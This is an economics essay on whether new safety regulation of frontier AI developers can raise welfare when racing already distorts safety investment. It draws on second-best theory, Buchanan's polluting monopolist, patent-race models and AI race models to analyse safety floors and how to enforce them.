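# Can new regulation of AI developers improve welfare when racing already distorts safety investment?

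## What second-best theory says about adding a rule to a distorted market

A handful of companies build the most capable AI models. In the United States they are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and Chinese firms such as DeepSeek and Alibaba compete with them. Each company invests in safety, which means spending money, computing power, staff and time to lower the chance or size of harm from a model. They test models for dangerous abilities before release, guard them against theft, train them to refuse certain requests, and accept the weeks of delay that this work takes. Some governments have begun to require parts of it. It is hard to tell whether such a requirement raises welfare (the total value of outcomes to everyone affected, net of harms and of the resources used up), because the market is already distorted in several ways.

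A distortion is anything that makes a private choice differ from the one that would maximise welfare. Part of the distortion in safety investment is an ordinary externality, a harm that falls on people other than the one who chooses. If a model helps someone carry out a cyberattack, the victims bear most of the damage and the developer bears little. A race adds to the distortion because arriving first earns much more than arriving second, so a developer that tests for another month risks losing first place to a rival. It would then lose the whole prize, although most of that prize would pass to the rival rather than be lost to society. The developer therefore has a reason to cut testing short and release early, which economists call preemption, even when another month of testing would have made society as a whole better off. Formal models of racing differ on how strong this incentive is.

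If developers spend too little on safety, a law that makes them spend more may still fail to improve welfare, because it can worsen other distortions. It may delay releases, raise prices, or keep a small firm out of the market, and some of those choices were already wrong for reasons unrelated to safety. A firm with few competitors may already charge too much and serve too few people. A useful model may already arrive later than it should, because its developer collects only part of the benefit. Removing every distortion would give the first-best outcome, but when at least one has to stay, the best available outcome is called the second best, and achieving it can require quite different rules.

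### The theorem

Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published the general result in 1956. Others had met the problem case by case, but Lipsey and Lancaster (1973), in *The General Theory of Second Best*, a corrected reprint, credit James Meade with what seemed the only earlier systematic treatment. Lancaster later described the proof in a recollection reproduced by Gradoz (2025), in *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best*. He and Lipsey first derived the conditions for the best outcome, then assumed that one of them could not be met and derived the conditions for the best outcome still possible.

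Let x₁ to xₙ be all the choices made in an economy. Welfare is a function F of these choices, and a second function G describes what resources and technology allow, so that only combinations with G = 0 are possible. Write Fᵢ for the change in F from a small increase in xᵢ, and Gᵢ likewise. Maximising F subject to G = 0 gives Fᵢ = λGᵢ for every choice, where λ is the value of slightly more resources. Dividing by the condition for the last choice gives the first-best rule:

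Fᵢ / Fₙ = Gᵢ / Gₙ, for every i.

In an efficient economy, the rate at which society is willing to swap one good for another equals the rate at which its resources allow it to. A textbook competitive market meets this condition because prices equal marginal cost.

Now suppose that something nobody can remove keeps the first choice off this rule, so that F₁/Fₙ = k × G₁/Gₙ with k different from 1. A monopolist who always charges above cost would do it. Call the gap C = F₁/Fₙ − k × G₁/Gₙ. The planner must now maximise F subject to both G = 0 and C = 0. The second constraint brings a multiplier of its own, μ, and the conditions become Fᵢ = λGᵢ + μCᵢ, where Cᵢ is the effect of a small increase in xᵢ on the gap. Dividing as before:

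Fᵢ / Fₙ = (λGᵢ + μCᵢ) / (λGₙ + μCₙ).

This reduces to the old rule only if μ is zero, meaning the constraint does not reduce welfare, or if Cᵢ/Gᵢ equals Cₙ/Gₙ. Neither holds in general. The terms Cᵢ depend on how each choice changes the value and cost of the distorted one, and those effects can be positive or negative. So when one first-best condition cannot be met, the others are generally no longer the right targets, and the best choices may depart from them in either direction.

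The algebra doesn't require the choices to be goods with prices, a point that *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* develops by separating the mathematical model from its usual economic interpretation. The choices can also be hours of testing or release dates.

Lancaster's example, in the recollection that Gradoz reproduces, had three sectors: a competitive one, a monopoly that no one can control, and a monopoly that the state regulates. The best price for the regulated monopoly was generally above its marginal cost, because pricing at marginal cost would draw too many customers from the uncontrolled monopoly, which overcharges. Lipsey's example came from trade. A small country makes good X, which is untaxed, and imports Y and Z. The duty on Z is fixed, and the country must choose the duty on Y. Lipsey (2007) restates the answer in *Reflections on the general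 theory of second best at its golden jubilee*. The best duty on Y is higher than the duty on Z if people consume Y together with X, and between zero and the duty on Z if Y is a substitute for both other goods. If people consume Y together with Z, the best policy is to subsidise Y. The same fixed distortion can therefore justify a high tax, a low tax or a subsidy, depending on how people consume Y with the other goods.

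The theorem shows only that moving one choice towards its first-best value does not guarantee a gain. A rule added to a distorted market may therefore fail, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that it will, and it does not support a general presumption against rules. Repealing a rule is also a piecemeal step towards the first best, so it can also lower welfare. Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, works out a case with three equally important goods, where one bears a 10 per cent tax that has to stay. Abolishing the tax on a second good then lowers welfare for any initial rate up to 9.6 per cent. If the fixed tax is 100 per cent, abolition lowers welfare for any rate up to 61 per cent. This happens because the two taxes partly offset each other's effects, so removing one increases the harm from the other.

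### Adding up what a rule changes

To find out whether a particular rule helps, one needs a way of adding up its effects. Take any choice that the rule alters, and ask how much welfare would change if there were slightly more of it, starting from what the market now delivers. That amount is the wedge. It is positive where the market provides too little, negative where it provides too much, and zero where there is no distortion. For a small tightening of a rule:

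change in welfare = sum over all affected choices of (wedge × change in the choice) − compliance resources − rent-seeking.

Compliance resources are the staff time and fees spent proving that a firm meets the rule. They exclude the cost of the safety work itself, which the wedge on safety already includes. Rent-seeking is spending to obtain or keep income that a rule protects, for instance by lobbying for a licence that shuts out competitors. It uses up resources without producing anything.

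Economists use the first part of this sum well beyond AI. In *Should We Tax Trade?*, Costinot and Werning (2026) derive tariffs from it. In their analysis, the right tariff on an import that affects carbon emissions is the social harm of carbon times the change in emissions that each unit of the import causes. When firms have market power, Costinot and Werning multiply each firm's markup by its change in employment and add up the results. Complications elsewhere in the economy alter the size of these changes but not the form of the sum. Costinot and Werning also say in passing that efficiency or redistribution may sometimes justify limiting technological progress, and they give artificial intelligence as one example.

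A made-up AI rule shows how the sum works. Suppose one more dollar of safety investment prevents four dollars of expected harm, but developers stop investing when the last dollar returns one dollar to them. The wedge on safety is then three dollars, so a rule that raises safety investment by $20 million produces a $60 million gain from safety. Suppose the rule also delays a release by a month, and that releasing a month earlier is worth $50 million more to society than to the developer because users get benefits they do not pay for. The delay then costs $50 million. After $5 million of compliance work and $10 million of lobbying, the rule lowers welfare by $5 million, even though it raises safety investment as intended.

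The result changes if the developer was instead releasing too early, mostly to take customers from a rival, so that releasing a month earlier is worth $50 million less to society than to the developer. Delay is then a benefit, and the same rule raises welfare by $95 million, although nothing about the safety investment has changed. Whether the rule raises welfare in this example depends on whether the market releases models too early or too late, which a regulator who looked only at safety would miss.

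The formula is exact only for small changes, because wedges shift as choices change. For a larger change, we have to add up the wedge over the full range of the change. If the wedge changes linearly, we can use the average of its starting and final values.

### A tax on a polluting monopolist

In 1969, James Buchanan gave the best-known example of a sensible rule doing harm. The standard remedy for pollution is a Pigouvian tax, which charges the polluter for the harm to others. Buchanan pointed out that this tax can reduce welfare if the polluter is a monopolist.

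Let demand be P = 100 − Q, where P is the price and Q the quantity sold. Each unit costs the producer 20 and does 10 of harm to outsiders, so its full social cost is 30. Welfare is what buyers would pay for all the units minus 30 per unit, or 70Q − Q²/2, which is highest at Q = 70. Tax revenue is not counted because one party pays what another receives.

Competing firms push the price down to their own cost of 20 and sell 80 units, which is too many. Welfare is 2,400. As in the textbook case, a tax of 10 raises their cost to 30, reduces sales to 70, and raises welfare to 2,450.

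A monopolist sells less because selling one more unit means lowering the price on all the others. Its extra revenue from one more unit is 100 − 2Q, and it stops where this equals its cost of 20. It sells 40 units at a price of 60, which is already 30 units below the best level, and welfare is 2,000. The tax of 10 cuts output to 35 units and welfare to 1,837.5. The fortieth unit is worth 60 to its buyer and costs society 30, so the wedge between the two is +30. At 35 units the wedge is +35, so losing five units at an average wedge of 32.5 lowers welfare by 162.5. The tax was the right size for the pollution, but the monopolist's high price had already cut pollution by more than was worthwhile.

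Whether the tax backfires depends on how harmful the product is. At a price of 60 and a private cost of 20, the monopolist's markup is 40. Counting the harm, the monopolist sells too little if the harm per unit is below 40 and too much if it is above 40. With harm of 50 per unit, the best output is 30, so a tax can help by reducing sales.

| Market | Harm per unit | Tax | Output | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
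| Competition | 10 | none | 80 | 2,400 |
| Competition | 10 | 10 | 70 | 2,450 |
| Monopoly | 10 | none | 40 | 2,000 |
| Monopoly | 10 | 10 | 35 | 1,837.5 |
| Monopoly | 50 | none | 40 | 400 |
| Monopoly | 50 | 20 | 30 | 450 |
| Monopoly | 50 | 50 | 15 | 337.5 |

Even in the very harmful case, a tax equal to the full harm is too high and leaves welfare lower than no tax would. The best tax is 20, because the markup already provides the rest of the needed cut in output. *Market structure, pigouvian taxation, and welfare* (Goel and Hsieh, 1997) similarly finds, in its own model, that these taxes can still be useful against a monopolist's pollution if the distortion from weak competition is small. Buchanan's case therefore depends on how the harm to outsiders compares with the distortion from weak competition, and anyone who cites it against a safety rule needs to estimate both. If a powerful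 model could cause very large harm to outsiders, the high-harm rows apply.

### When one distortion can be corrected on its own

The tax in this example falls on output, although the harm comes from smoke. Plott, in *Externalities and Corrective Taxes*, objected that economists from Pigou onwards had made this mistake. If every unit makes the same amount of smoke, as in the example above, the two taxes have the same effect. But if the factory can fit a filter, only a tax on smoke gives it a reason to do so. For AI, testing and security correspond to the filter, and a rule that simply makes it harder to release models corresponds to the tax on output.

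Bhagwati (1969), in *The Generalized Theory of Distortions and Welfare*, turned this into a general rule, often called targeting, that the best intervention acts directly on the source of the distortion. A harmful side effect of production calls for a tax on production, and a distorted wage calls for a tax or subsidy on labour. A tariff might help with either, but it would also create a new distortion. Bhagwati adds that when a government wants to hold some quantity at a chosen level regardless of the market outcome, acting on that quantity directly loses the least welfare. By this logic, a legislature that wants a minimum of safety testing should require the testing rather than cap computing power in the hope that testing will follow.

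Targeting answers much of the pessimism, but it requires an instrument for each distortion. Buchanan's monopolist has two distortions, the harm from pollution and the markup. To reach the first-best output of 70 when harm is 10, a government would charge the monopolist 10 per unit for pollution and pay it a subsidy of 70 per unit to expand, for a net payment of 60 per unit. It is hard to imagine a legislature voting to pay a polluting monopolist. When the second instrument is politically infeasible, the problem is second best again. Lipsey replies to Bhagwati with the general version of this point, that nobody can attack every distortion at its source in an economy with many of them, and removing some changes the effect of those that remain.

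Another reply is that most distortions have little effect on one another. Lipsey reports that Davis and Whinston (1962), in *Welfare Economics and the Theory of Second Best*, argued that the theorem does not apply between parts of the economy that do not interact, for instance where there are no externalities and the goods are neither substitutes nor complements. The derivation above shows why. If two choices have no effect on the gap C, their Cᵢ terms are zero and the first-best rule between them still holds. A regulator could then correct one sector and ignore distortions in another.

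Lipsey accepts the logic and says that he and Lancaster saw their own message as close to that of Davis and Whinston, but he knows of few, if any, real cases of such separation. He disagrees in the same way with Arnold Harberger, who argued in 1971 that only choices both distorted and affected by a policy matter, and that there are usually few of them. Lipsey guesses that close to 100 per cent of economic activity is distorted. Even if he is right, the task need not be hopeless, because many products barely respond to how long a developer tests a model, and a wedge multiplied by a negligible change is negligible. But separation is a poor assumption within the AI industry, where testing time and release dates are linked almost by definition.

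Ng (2017) argues in *Towards a Theory of Third‐Best*, first published in 1977, that a regulator who cannot tell which way to move should keep to the simple first-best rule. He assumes that the damage grows faster the further a rule is from its best setting. Suppose the first-best setting is 0, distortions elsewhere have moved the best setting to either +2 or −2 with equal chances, and the loss is the square of the distance from the best setting. Staying at 0 loses 4 for certain. Moving to +1 loses 1 if the guess is right and 9 if it is wrong, an average of 5, so staying at 0 has the lower expected loss.

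Lipsey objects in *Generality Versus Context Specificity* that Ng's regulator begins at the first-best setting, whereas a real one begins wherever history has left things. The same arithmetic applies at any starting point, so it supports leaving the existing rule unchanged, whatever it is. Lipsey also doubts the assumption that each further increase in a tax does more damage than the last. A rising tax on one good cannot drive the welfare of a whole society to zero, so the extra damage must eventually start to shrink. In his numerical example this happens only at a tax of about 106 per cent, which he concedes is too high to matter much in practice. Ng replied in *Theory of Third Best* that he had never tried to refute the second-best theorem and that piecemeal policy can still be useful if people apply it properly.

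Lipsey's point about the status quo seems right on its own terms, and it would count against new AI rules if regulators were as ignorant as he assumes. But keeping the status quo is not safe when technology keeps changing. Bhagwati describes cases in which a country's technology improves and the country ends up worse off, because growth enlarges the loss from an uncorrected distortion. Regulators also usually know something about the best setting. If they know which direction it lies in, but not how far away it is, they can make a small move in that direction and be sure of a gain. For safety investment alone, the direction is fairly clear, since both the externality and the fear of losing the race reduce it, but the rule's other effects are uncertain.

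A small dose of a corrective policy may not improve welfare if its side effects fall on choices that are already distorted. Lipsey traces the opposite argument, that a little of the policy must be better than none, to Bhagwati and two co-authors. On this argument, the first small dose brings a gain in proportion to its size, while the new distortion it creates starts from zero and does almost no harm at first. This assumes that the side effects fall on choices whose wedge is zero, and Lipsey objects that such choices are hard to find. If a rule delays releases that already come too late, even the first day of delay does its full harm, so starting small gives no protection.

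A deeper problem for AI is that the wedges themselves are hard to estimate. Lipsey argues that when firms develop new technology under real uncertainty, nobody can define the efficient allocation in advance, because nobody knows what it would have produced. Any figure for the wedge on faster AI progress is therefore partly a matter of judgement. Lipsey recommends asking narrower questions, such as which of several schemes would cut emissions by a given amount at the least cost. Regulators can likewise compare the costs of two safety rules that are expected to reduce risk equally. They don't need to settle how fast AI should advance first, as long as both rules delay releases by about the same amount.

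## How a race lowers safety investment

A developer would neglect harm to outsiders even if it were the only company building advanced AI, but rivals also make it fear losing first place.

Suppose a developer has finished a model and could test it for another month at a cost of $10 million. The testing would reduce expected harm by $40 million, including $12 million that the developer itself would bear through lawsuits and lost customers. A developer without rivals runs the tests because they save it more than they cost. A second month would also cost $10 million and would reduce expected harm by another $30 million, but only $9 million of that harm would fall on the developer. The developer therefore skips the second month, although society would gain a net $20 million from it.

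Suppose the developer now has a rival, and each month of waiting lowers the developer's chance of winning a $500 million prize by five percentage points. Waiting then costs it another $25 million a month in expected winnings, so it skips both months. Society doesn't lose that $25 million, because the rival gains it.

If the developer had to count all the harm, it would test for the first month (40 is more than 35) but not the second (30 is less than 35). It would also test for just one month if the contest disappeared but it still ignored harm to outsiders. Either correction alone restores one month of testing and both together restore two, so in this example each cause accounts for one of the two lost months.

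### Patent races

Economists modeled races between firms for a patent long before AI. In Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), identical firms each make one investment, and their completion dates are random. Spending more makes an early date more likely, and the first firm to finish takes the whole prize. Each firm weighs its spending against its own chance of winning but ignores how that spending lowers the other firms' chances, so it invests more than would be best for the industry as a whole. Too many firms also enter. With more firms in the race, each one spends less, but the first success still comes sooner.

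In a simplified version, suppose the prize is worth $100 million on the day of success, future money is discounted at 10 per cent a year, and the average wait in years is 10 divided by total spending in millions of dollars. A planner would spend $9 million and wait 13 months on average, making the prize worth $90 million today and the net gain $81 million. Two competing firms would spend $25 million each and wait about ten weeks on average. The prize would then be worth $98 million today, but the net gain would be only $48 million, because the firms would spend $41 million more than the planner to raise the prize's value by $8 million.

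This calculation counts the winner's prize as the whole benefit to society. If society gains much more from the invention than the winner collects, the extra speed may justify the extra spending. In the example, the firms spend too much unless success is worth more than about 26 times as much to society as to the winner. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, likewise find only that competition in research can push innovation past the best level. They add that firms may choose research projects with too little risk of failure, which is separate from the risk of harming anyone.

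Georgiadis points out in *Module 11*, a set of lecture notes on innovation, that in patent races with several stages, the incentive to invest weakens as the gap between firms widens. The gap matters even more when a firm can gain speed by giving up safety.

### Capability, safety and enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each developer has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The developer with the highest score, c − s, wins the race. Its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level.

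A developer receives a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI works, the developer receives 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. If e = 0, the developer does not mind who wins, and if e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by a gap D. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake by choosing a level just below s − D. The runner-up would then get about s − D, because that is the chance that its AI works. By staying behind it gets (1 − e)s. It has no reason to overtake as long as

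s − D ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

The leader chooses the highest safety level at which the runner-up stays behind, which is the smaller of 1 and D/e.

When e = 0.8 and the gap is 0.2, the leader's safety level is 0.25, so the chance of disaster is 75 per cent. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5 instead, the runner-up could win with a safety level of 0.3. It would prefer to do so, because its expected payoff would be 0.3 rather than the 0.1 it gets by staying behind. If a third developer enters halfway between the two, the gap falls to 0.1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.125, and the chance of disaster rises to 87.5 per cent.

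The original two developers would both gain if both chose full safety. The same leader would still win and would get 1 instead of 0.25, while the runner-up would get 0.2 instead of 0.05. But if the leader chose full safety, the runner-up could lower its own safety to just under 0.8, win, and get almost 0.8.

In this model, developers underinvest in safety only because they are racing. A developer without rivals would choose s = 1, because it has no use for speed and a disaster would leave it with nothing. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) points out that the disaster need not be human extinction, since an accident that led governments to ban the technology would also leave every developer with nothing. The model does not cover accidents that mainly hurt the public. These create the ordinary externality, and even a sole developer would invest too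 little in preventing them.

To find the average risk, Armstrong and colleagues draw each developer's capability at random between 0 and a maximum m. Raising m makes skill matter more relative to cutting corners, and always lowers the risk. When developers know all the capabilities and m is below e, the average chance of disaster with n developers is 1 − m/(e(n + 1)). This chance rises with n because the average capability gap between the top two developers shrinks. The table applies the paper's formulas to m = 0.6 and e = 0.8.

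| What developers know | Chance of disaster, two developers | Chance of disaster, five developers |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 62.5% | 85.0% |
| Only their own | 77.8% | 88.1% |
| Everyone's | 75.0% | 87.5% |

Armstrong and colleagues find that developers are always safest when they know nothing about capabilities. They then cannot tell when the race is close enough for a cut in safety to decide the winner. Armstrong and colleagues write in their abstract that danger increases the more developers know, but they qualify this in the body of the paper. When skill matters little and enmity is below its maximum, as in the table, developers that know everyone's capability can be safer than developers that know only their own.

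Adding developers usually raises the chance of disaster, except when capability matters a great deal and each developer knows only its own. In that case, only weak developers cut safety, and a weak developer is less likely to win in a larger field. With e = 0.5 and m = 6, the chance of disaster is 2.1 per cent with two developers and 0.5 per cent with five.

The model's main weakness is that it assumes a fixed trade-off between safety and speed. A developer gives up one unit of score for each unit of safety, however good its safety research is, and it chooses its safety level only once. The model explains why a close race is dangerous, but its probabilities are not forecasts.

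### How much of the incentive comes from the contest

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to measure the separate incentives to race. Developers in the paper choose how much of their computing power to devote to making models more capable, while safety research stays at 5 per cent. Going slower can still reduce danger, because safety knowledge has more time to build up before each new level of capability. A catastrophe at any developer destroys what all of them own. If they survive, they compete for a commercial prize, and each month of head start improves a developer's odds of winning it.

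Gan asks how much a month of delay must reduce the danger before a developer accepts it, and calls this amount the hurdle. The measure of danger is cumulative hazard, which is close to the probability of catastrophe when both are small. Suppose there are N developers and slowing down reduces hazard by V per month. When one developer waits a month, total hazard falls by only V/N, because it is responsible for only one Nth of the danger. The delay costs it r, the monthly discount rate, because its income comes later. It also costs κ(N − 1)π/N in lost odds of winning, where κ measures how strongly a head start affects the odds and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. Setting the benefit equal to the cost and multiplying by N gives

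hurdle = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

If one rule set the same pace for all developers, the hurdle would be only r. The whole reduction in hazard would count, and nobody would lose ground to a rival. For three developers, Gan's figures are:

- discounting, r: 0.25 per cent a month
- the hazard externality, (N − 1)r: 0.50 per cent a month
- the contest, κ(N − 1)π: 7.5 per cent a month

The total is about 8.3 per cent, or 33 times the hurdle under a common rule.

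Gan calculates the figure for the contest as what remains after discounting and the hazard externality, rather than observing it directly. The calculation uses a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Gan also assumes that competing developers put half their computing power into capability research. At that pace, a month of delay would reduce hazard by 8.3 per cent. Discounting and the hazard externality justify giving up a reduction of only 0.75 per cent, so Gan sets the strength of the contest to account for the rest.

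The next table shows what happens when Gan removes each force. The last column gives the results when racing carries a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe.

| Forces removed | Capability research, share of computing power | Chance of catastrophe | Capability research if racing carries a 25% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| Contest | 0.33% | 12% | 5.2% |
| Hazard externality | 3.1% | 33% | 3.1% |
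| Both | 0.06% | 6% | 0.72% |

Removing the contest closes 91 per cent of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule if it is done before the hazard externality is removed, and 39 per cent if it is done after, for an average of 65 per cent. The order matters here, unlike in the testing example, because a developer that counts only a third of the danger it causes needs three times the reduction in hazard to make up for any private loss from delay. Once developers count all the danger they cause, the contest adds only 2.5 per cent a month to the hurdle instead of 7.5. At the lower level of danger, removing the contest closes 69 per cent of the difference if done first and 20 per cent if done second. The average is 44 per cent, so the hazard externality explains more of the difference than the contest does.

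When a developer expects less danger, a weaker contest is enough to make it race. If the racing risk is below about 12 per cent, discounting and the hazard externality alone would push developers past the assumed pace. Gan reports median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent from surveys of AI researchers, although those estimates are not conditional on the rapid progress his model assumes. If AI company leaders hold similar views, their speed is not good evidence of a strong contest.

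Gan's hazard externality includes only the losses that a developer's speed imposes on other developers, so it disappears when there is only one developer (N = 1). It omits the public's losses from a catastrophe, and including them would favour a slower pace than Gan's common rule. It also omits the benefits customers would get from earlier AI, which would favour a faster pace.

In the same model, publishing research has a different effect from revealing who is ahead. If every developer released its capability findings at once, nobody could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, developers publish late and leave things out, and their findings also reach foreign rivals. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, developers learn how close their rivals are but cannot use their work, so they still race.

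### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

People often describe AI development as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) reports that participants at an event disagreed about whether this description fits a race to build AI that improves itself. That depends on how likely a disaster is and how much worse it would be than losing the race.

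Suppose two developers can each build a powerful AI or hold back. If neither builds, each gets a payoff of 0. If both build, each has an even chance of being first. If the first AI is safe, its developer gets W and the rival gets −L. If it causes a disaster, which happens with probability p, both get −H.

If the rival holds back, building is worth (1 − p)W − pH, where p is the probability of disaster, W is the value of winning and H is the harm from a disaster. This is positive only if p is below W/(W + H), a threshold that does not depend on how bad it is to lose. The threshold is 50 per cent when disaster is as bad as winning is good, 10 per cent when disaster is nine times as bad, and 1 per cent when it is ninety-nine times as bad.

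If the rival builds, a developer's expected payoff is −(1 − p)L − pH from holding back and (1 − p)(W − L)/2 − pH from building. The expected harm from disaster, pH, is the same in both cases, so building is better whenever p is below 1 and winning is better than losing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds the same cancellation in a model of investment timing.

When p is below the threshold, each developer builds regardless of what the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma if both would prefer that neither build. Above the threshold, the game becomes a stag hunt, in which each developer wants to hold back if the other does and to build if the other builds. Restraint is then stable once both trust each other, but a developer still gains nothing by holding back alone. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a related division in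 a longer race, where low risk sustains racing indefinitely and high risk rules it out.

Restraint against a rival that builds anyway can pay only if a second racer makes disaster more likely. Armstrong and colleagues' model gives a reason to expect this, because a developer without rivals has no reason to cut safety. Let the risk be p when one developer builds and q when both do. Holding back then pays if

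(q − p)H > (1 − q)(W − L)/2 + (1 − p)L.

Suppose a developer values winning at 1 and disaster at −20, and a second racer raises the risk of disaster from 5 to 10 per cent. The added risk lowers the developer's expected value by 1, so it should race only if the other gains from joining exceed 1. If it values losing at 0, those gains are only 0.45 and it should hold back. If it values losing at −2, they are 1.45 and it should race. The two options are equal when it values losing at −1.1. In this example, the developer should therefore hold back if it sees a rival's victory as a mild disappointment, but race if it sees it as a calamity.

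In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the answer also depends on whether risks add up. Its results follow if starting self-improvement is worth 1 to the player that starts it and the risk from one start gives both players some expected loss. When the risks add up, a loss of 3/4 per start gives a prisoner's dilemma, and a loss of 3/2 makes starting a bad idea whatever the other player does. When a second start adds no further risk, a loss of 3/2 gives a stag hunt.

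Both sides may prefer racing to mutual caution. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two players who always cut corners expect 68 points each, before counting the risk of disaster, and two who always play safe expect 59 each. Mutual caution gives a higher expected score only if cutting corners carries more than about a 13 per cent chance of losing everything.

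These games mostly model the choice of whether to build AI at all. Safety investment is a matter of degree, which makes restraint harder to sustain. Under Gan's common rule, a small increase in everyone's speed would leave the developers' total payoff about the same. But a developer that speeds up slightly on its own adds little danger and takes some of the prize from the others. Each therefore has a reason to break a voluntary agreement, even when a full race carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If only one developer slows to the common pace, its two rivals reduce their capability research only from 50 to 35 per cent of computing power. The chance of catastrophe then falls to 57 per cent, compared with 6 per cent when all three slow down. In these models, two developers that trust each other could keep an agreement not to build a very dangerous AI, but an agreement on how long to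 test one would still need enforcement.

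## The case for a safety floor that binds every developer

A safety floor is a legal minimum level of safety that a developer must meet. The argument for one is that if every developer has to do the same testing, none falls behind by doing it. Each can then take the precautions it would have wanted to take if it knew its rivals would take them too.

In the earlier testing example, a developer skips two worthwhile months of testing because each month of waiting costs it $25 million in expected winnings. Suppose its only rival is in the same position, and a law requires both to test for one month. Because both are delayed equally, neither loses the $25 million. Each developer spends $10 million on testing and avoids $12 million of its own losses, so both are better off than without the law. Society gains a net $30 million from each developer's month of testing.

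If the law requires a second month of testing, each developer spends another $10 million and saves itself only $9 million, but other people avoid $21 million of harm. A developer that cares only about its profits should therefore oppose a two-month floor but want a one-month floor, even though it would break a voluntary promise to test for one month.

### What enforcement needs

Once the floor exists, each developer would still like to break it in secret while its rival complies. By skipping the second month, a developer gains $25 million in expected winnings and saves $10 million in testing costs, but bears $9 million of extra losses. It comes out $26 million ahead, so it will comply only if

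chance of detection × penalty > gain from breaking the rule.

The fine has to exceed $104 million if inspectors catch one violation in four, and $260 million if they catch one in ten. Near the end of a close race, one skipped month might decide the whole $500 million prize, and then the fine would have to exceed $2 billion even with a one-in-four chance of detection. Many developers could not pay that, and raising a fine beyond what a company can pay adds no deterrence.

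A regulator can avoid part of this problem by inspecting models before release and blocking any whose developer skipped tests. The developer then risks losing the prize itself. If it has about an even chance of winning $500 million, a one-in-ten chance of detection is enough to stop it from skipping the second month. Early inspection also matters because a fine imposed after a catastrophe comes too late to prevent it.

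Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. It commits them to safety controls and outside audits but, as Gan points out, sets no penalties, so a company that breaks it risks little beyond its reputation. That might be enough if developers thought disaster so likely that each wanted to hold back as long as the others did. Inspections would then mostly reassure each developer that the others were holding back.

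### A floor in the race model

In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, the developer with the highest score for capability minus safety wins. With a capability gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, the winner's safety level is 0.25, which means a 75 per cent chance of disaster. Armstrong and colleagues do not work out what a legal minimum safety level would do, so the results here are calculated from their model's rules and are not published findings.

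Suppose both developers must choose a safety level of at least 0.5. The follower can overtake only if its safety level is more than 0.2 below the leader's, and it cannot legally go below 0.5. The leader can therefore raise its safety to 0.7 and still win. The chance of disaster falls from 75 to 30 per cent. Both developers gain, because the leader's expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.7 and the follower's from 0.05 to 0.14.

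The leader ends up well above the legal minimum because the floor works by restricting the follower. The winner's safety equals the floor plus the gap between the developers, up to a maximum of 1, as long as this exceeds the 0.25 that the leader would choose anyway. Even a floor of 0.1, which the leader already exceeds, raises the leader's safety to 0.3 because the follower can no longer cut safety to almost nothing. If the two developers are level, the race drives safety down to the floor, or to zero if there is no floor.

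The calculation assumes that a developer can speed up only by giving up safety. In Gan's model, developers can also take computing power away from customers. When every developer must use 25 per cent of its computing power for safety research instead of 5 per cent, the share going to capability research rises from 50 to 75 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 per cent. With the same safety share and a common limit on capability research, the chance would be 4 per cent. Gan probably overstates how far developers would speed up, because serving customers earns them nothing in his model. Still, a floor on safety spending alone leaves developers free to race in other ways.

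The most important omission from Armstrong and colleagues' model is the value lost through delay. In the model, a successful AI is worth the same whenever it arrives, so society loses nothing from extra safety. This hardly affects the conclusion in the example, because the floor raises the chance of success from 25 to 70 per cent, and delay would have to destroy about 64 per cent of the value of success to cancel that gain. But if developers were already 98 per cent safe and a floor raised this to 99 per cent, losing about 1 per cent of the value would cancel the gain. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, a delay of about five weeks would cause that loss.

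The model also treats a legal safety level as real safety. If developers can pass the required tests without making their AI systems safer, the floor adds costs and delay without lowering the chance of disaster.

### Rivals beyond the regulator's reach

The main objection to a floor is that a national law may not bind foreign developers, and politicians and companies press it hard. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) recounts how supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI regulation warned in 2025 that the United States would otherwise lose the AI race to China. Congress did not enact the ban.

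Suppose a safety floor of 0.3 binds only the leader. The follower can now win with a safety level of just under 0.1, and it prefers this to staying behind, where its expected payoff would be 0.06. The winner's safety therefore falls from 0.25 to about 0.1, which makes disaster more likely. If the floor is 0.5, the follower wins with a safety level of about 0.3, which is slightly safer than with no floor.

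| Floor | Who must meet it | Winner | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody | Leader | 0.25 | 75% | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | Both | Leader | 0.3 | 70% | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | Both | Leader | 0.7 | 30% | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | Follower only | Leader | 0.7 | 30% | 0.7 |
| 0.3 | Leader only | Follower | about 0.1 | 90% | 0.02 |
| 0.45 | Leader only | Follower | about 0.25 | 75% | 0.05 |
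| 0.5 | Leader only | Follower | about 0.3 | 70% | 0.06 |

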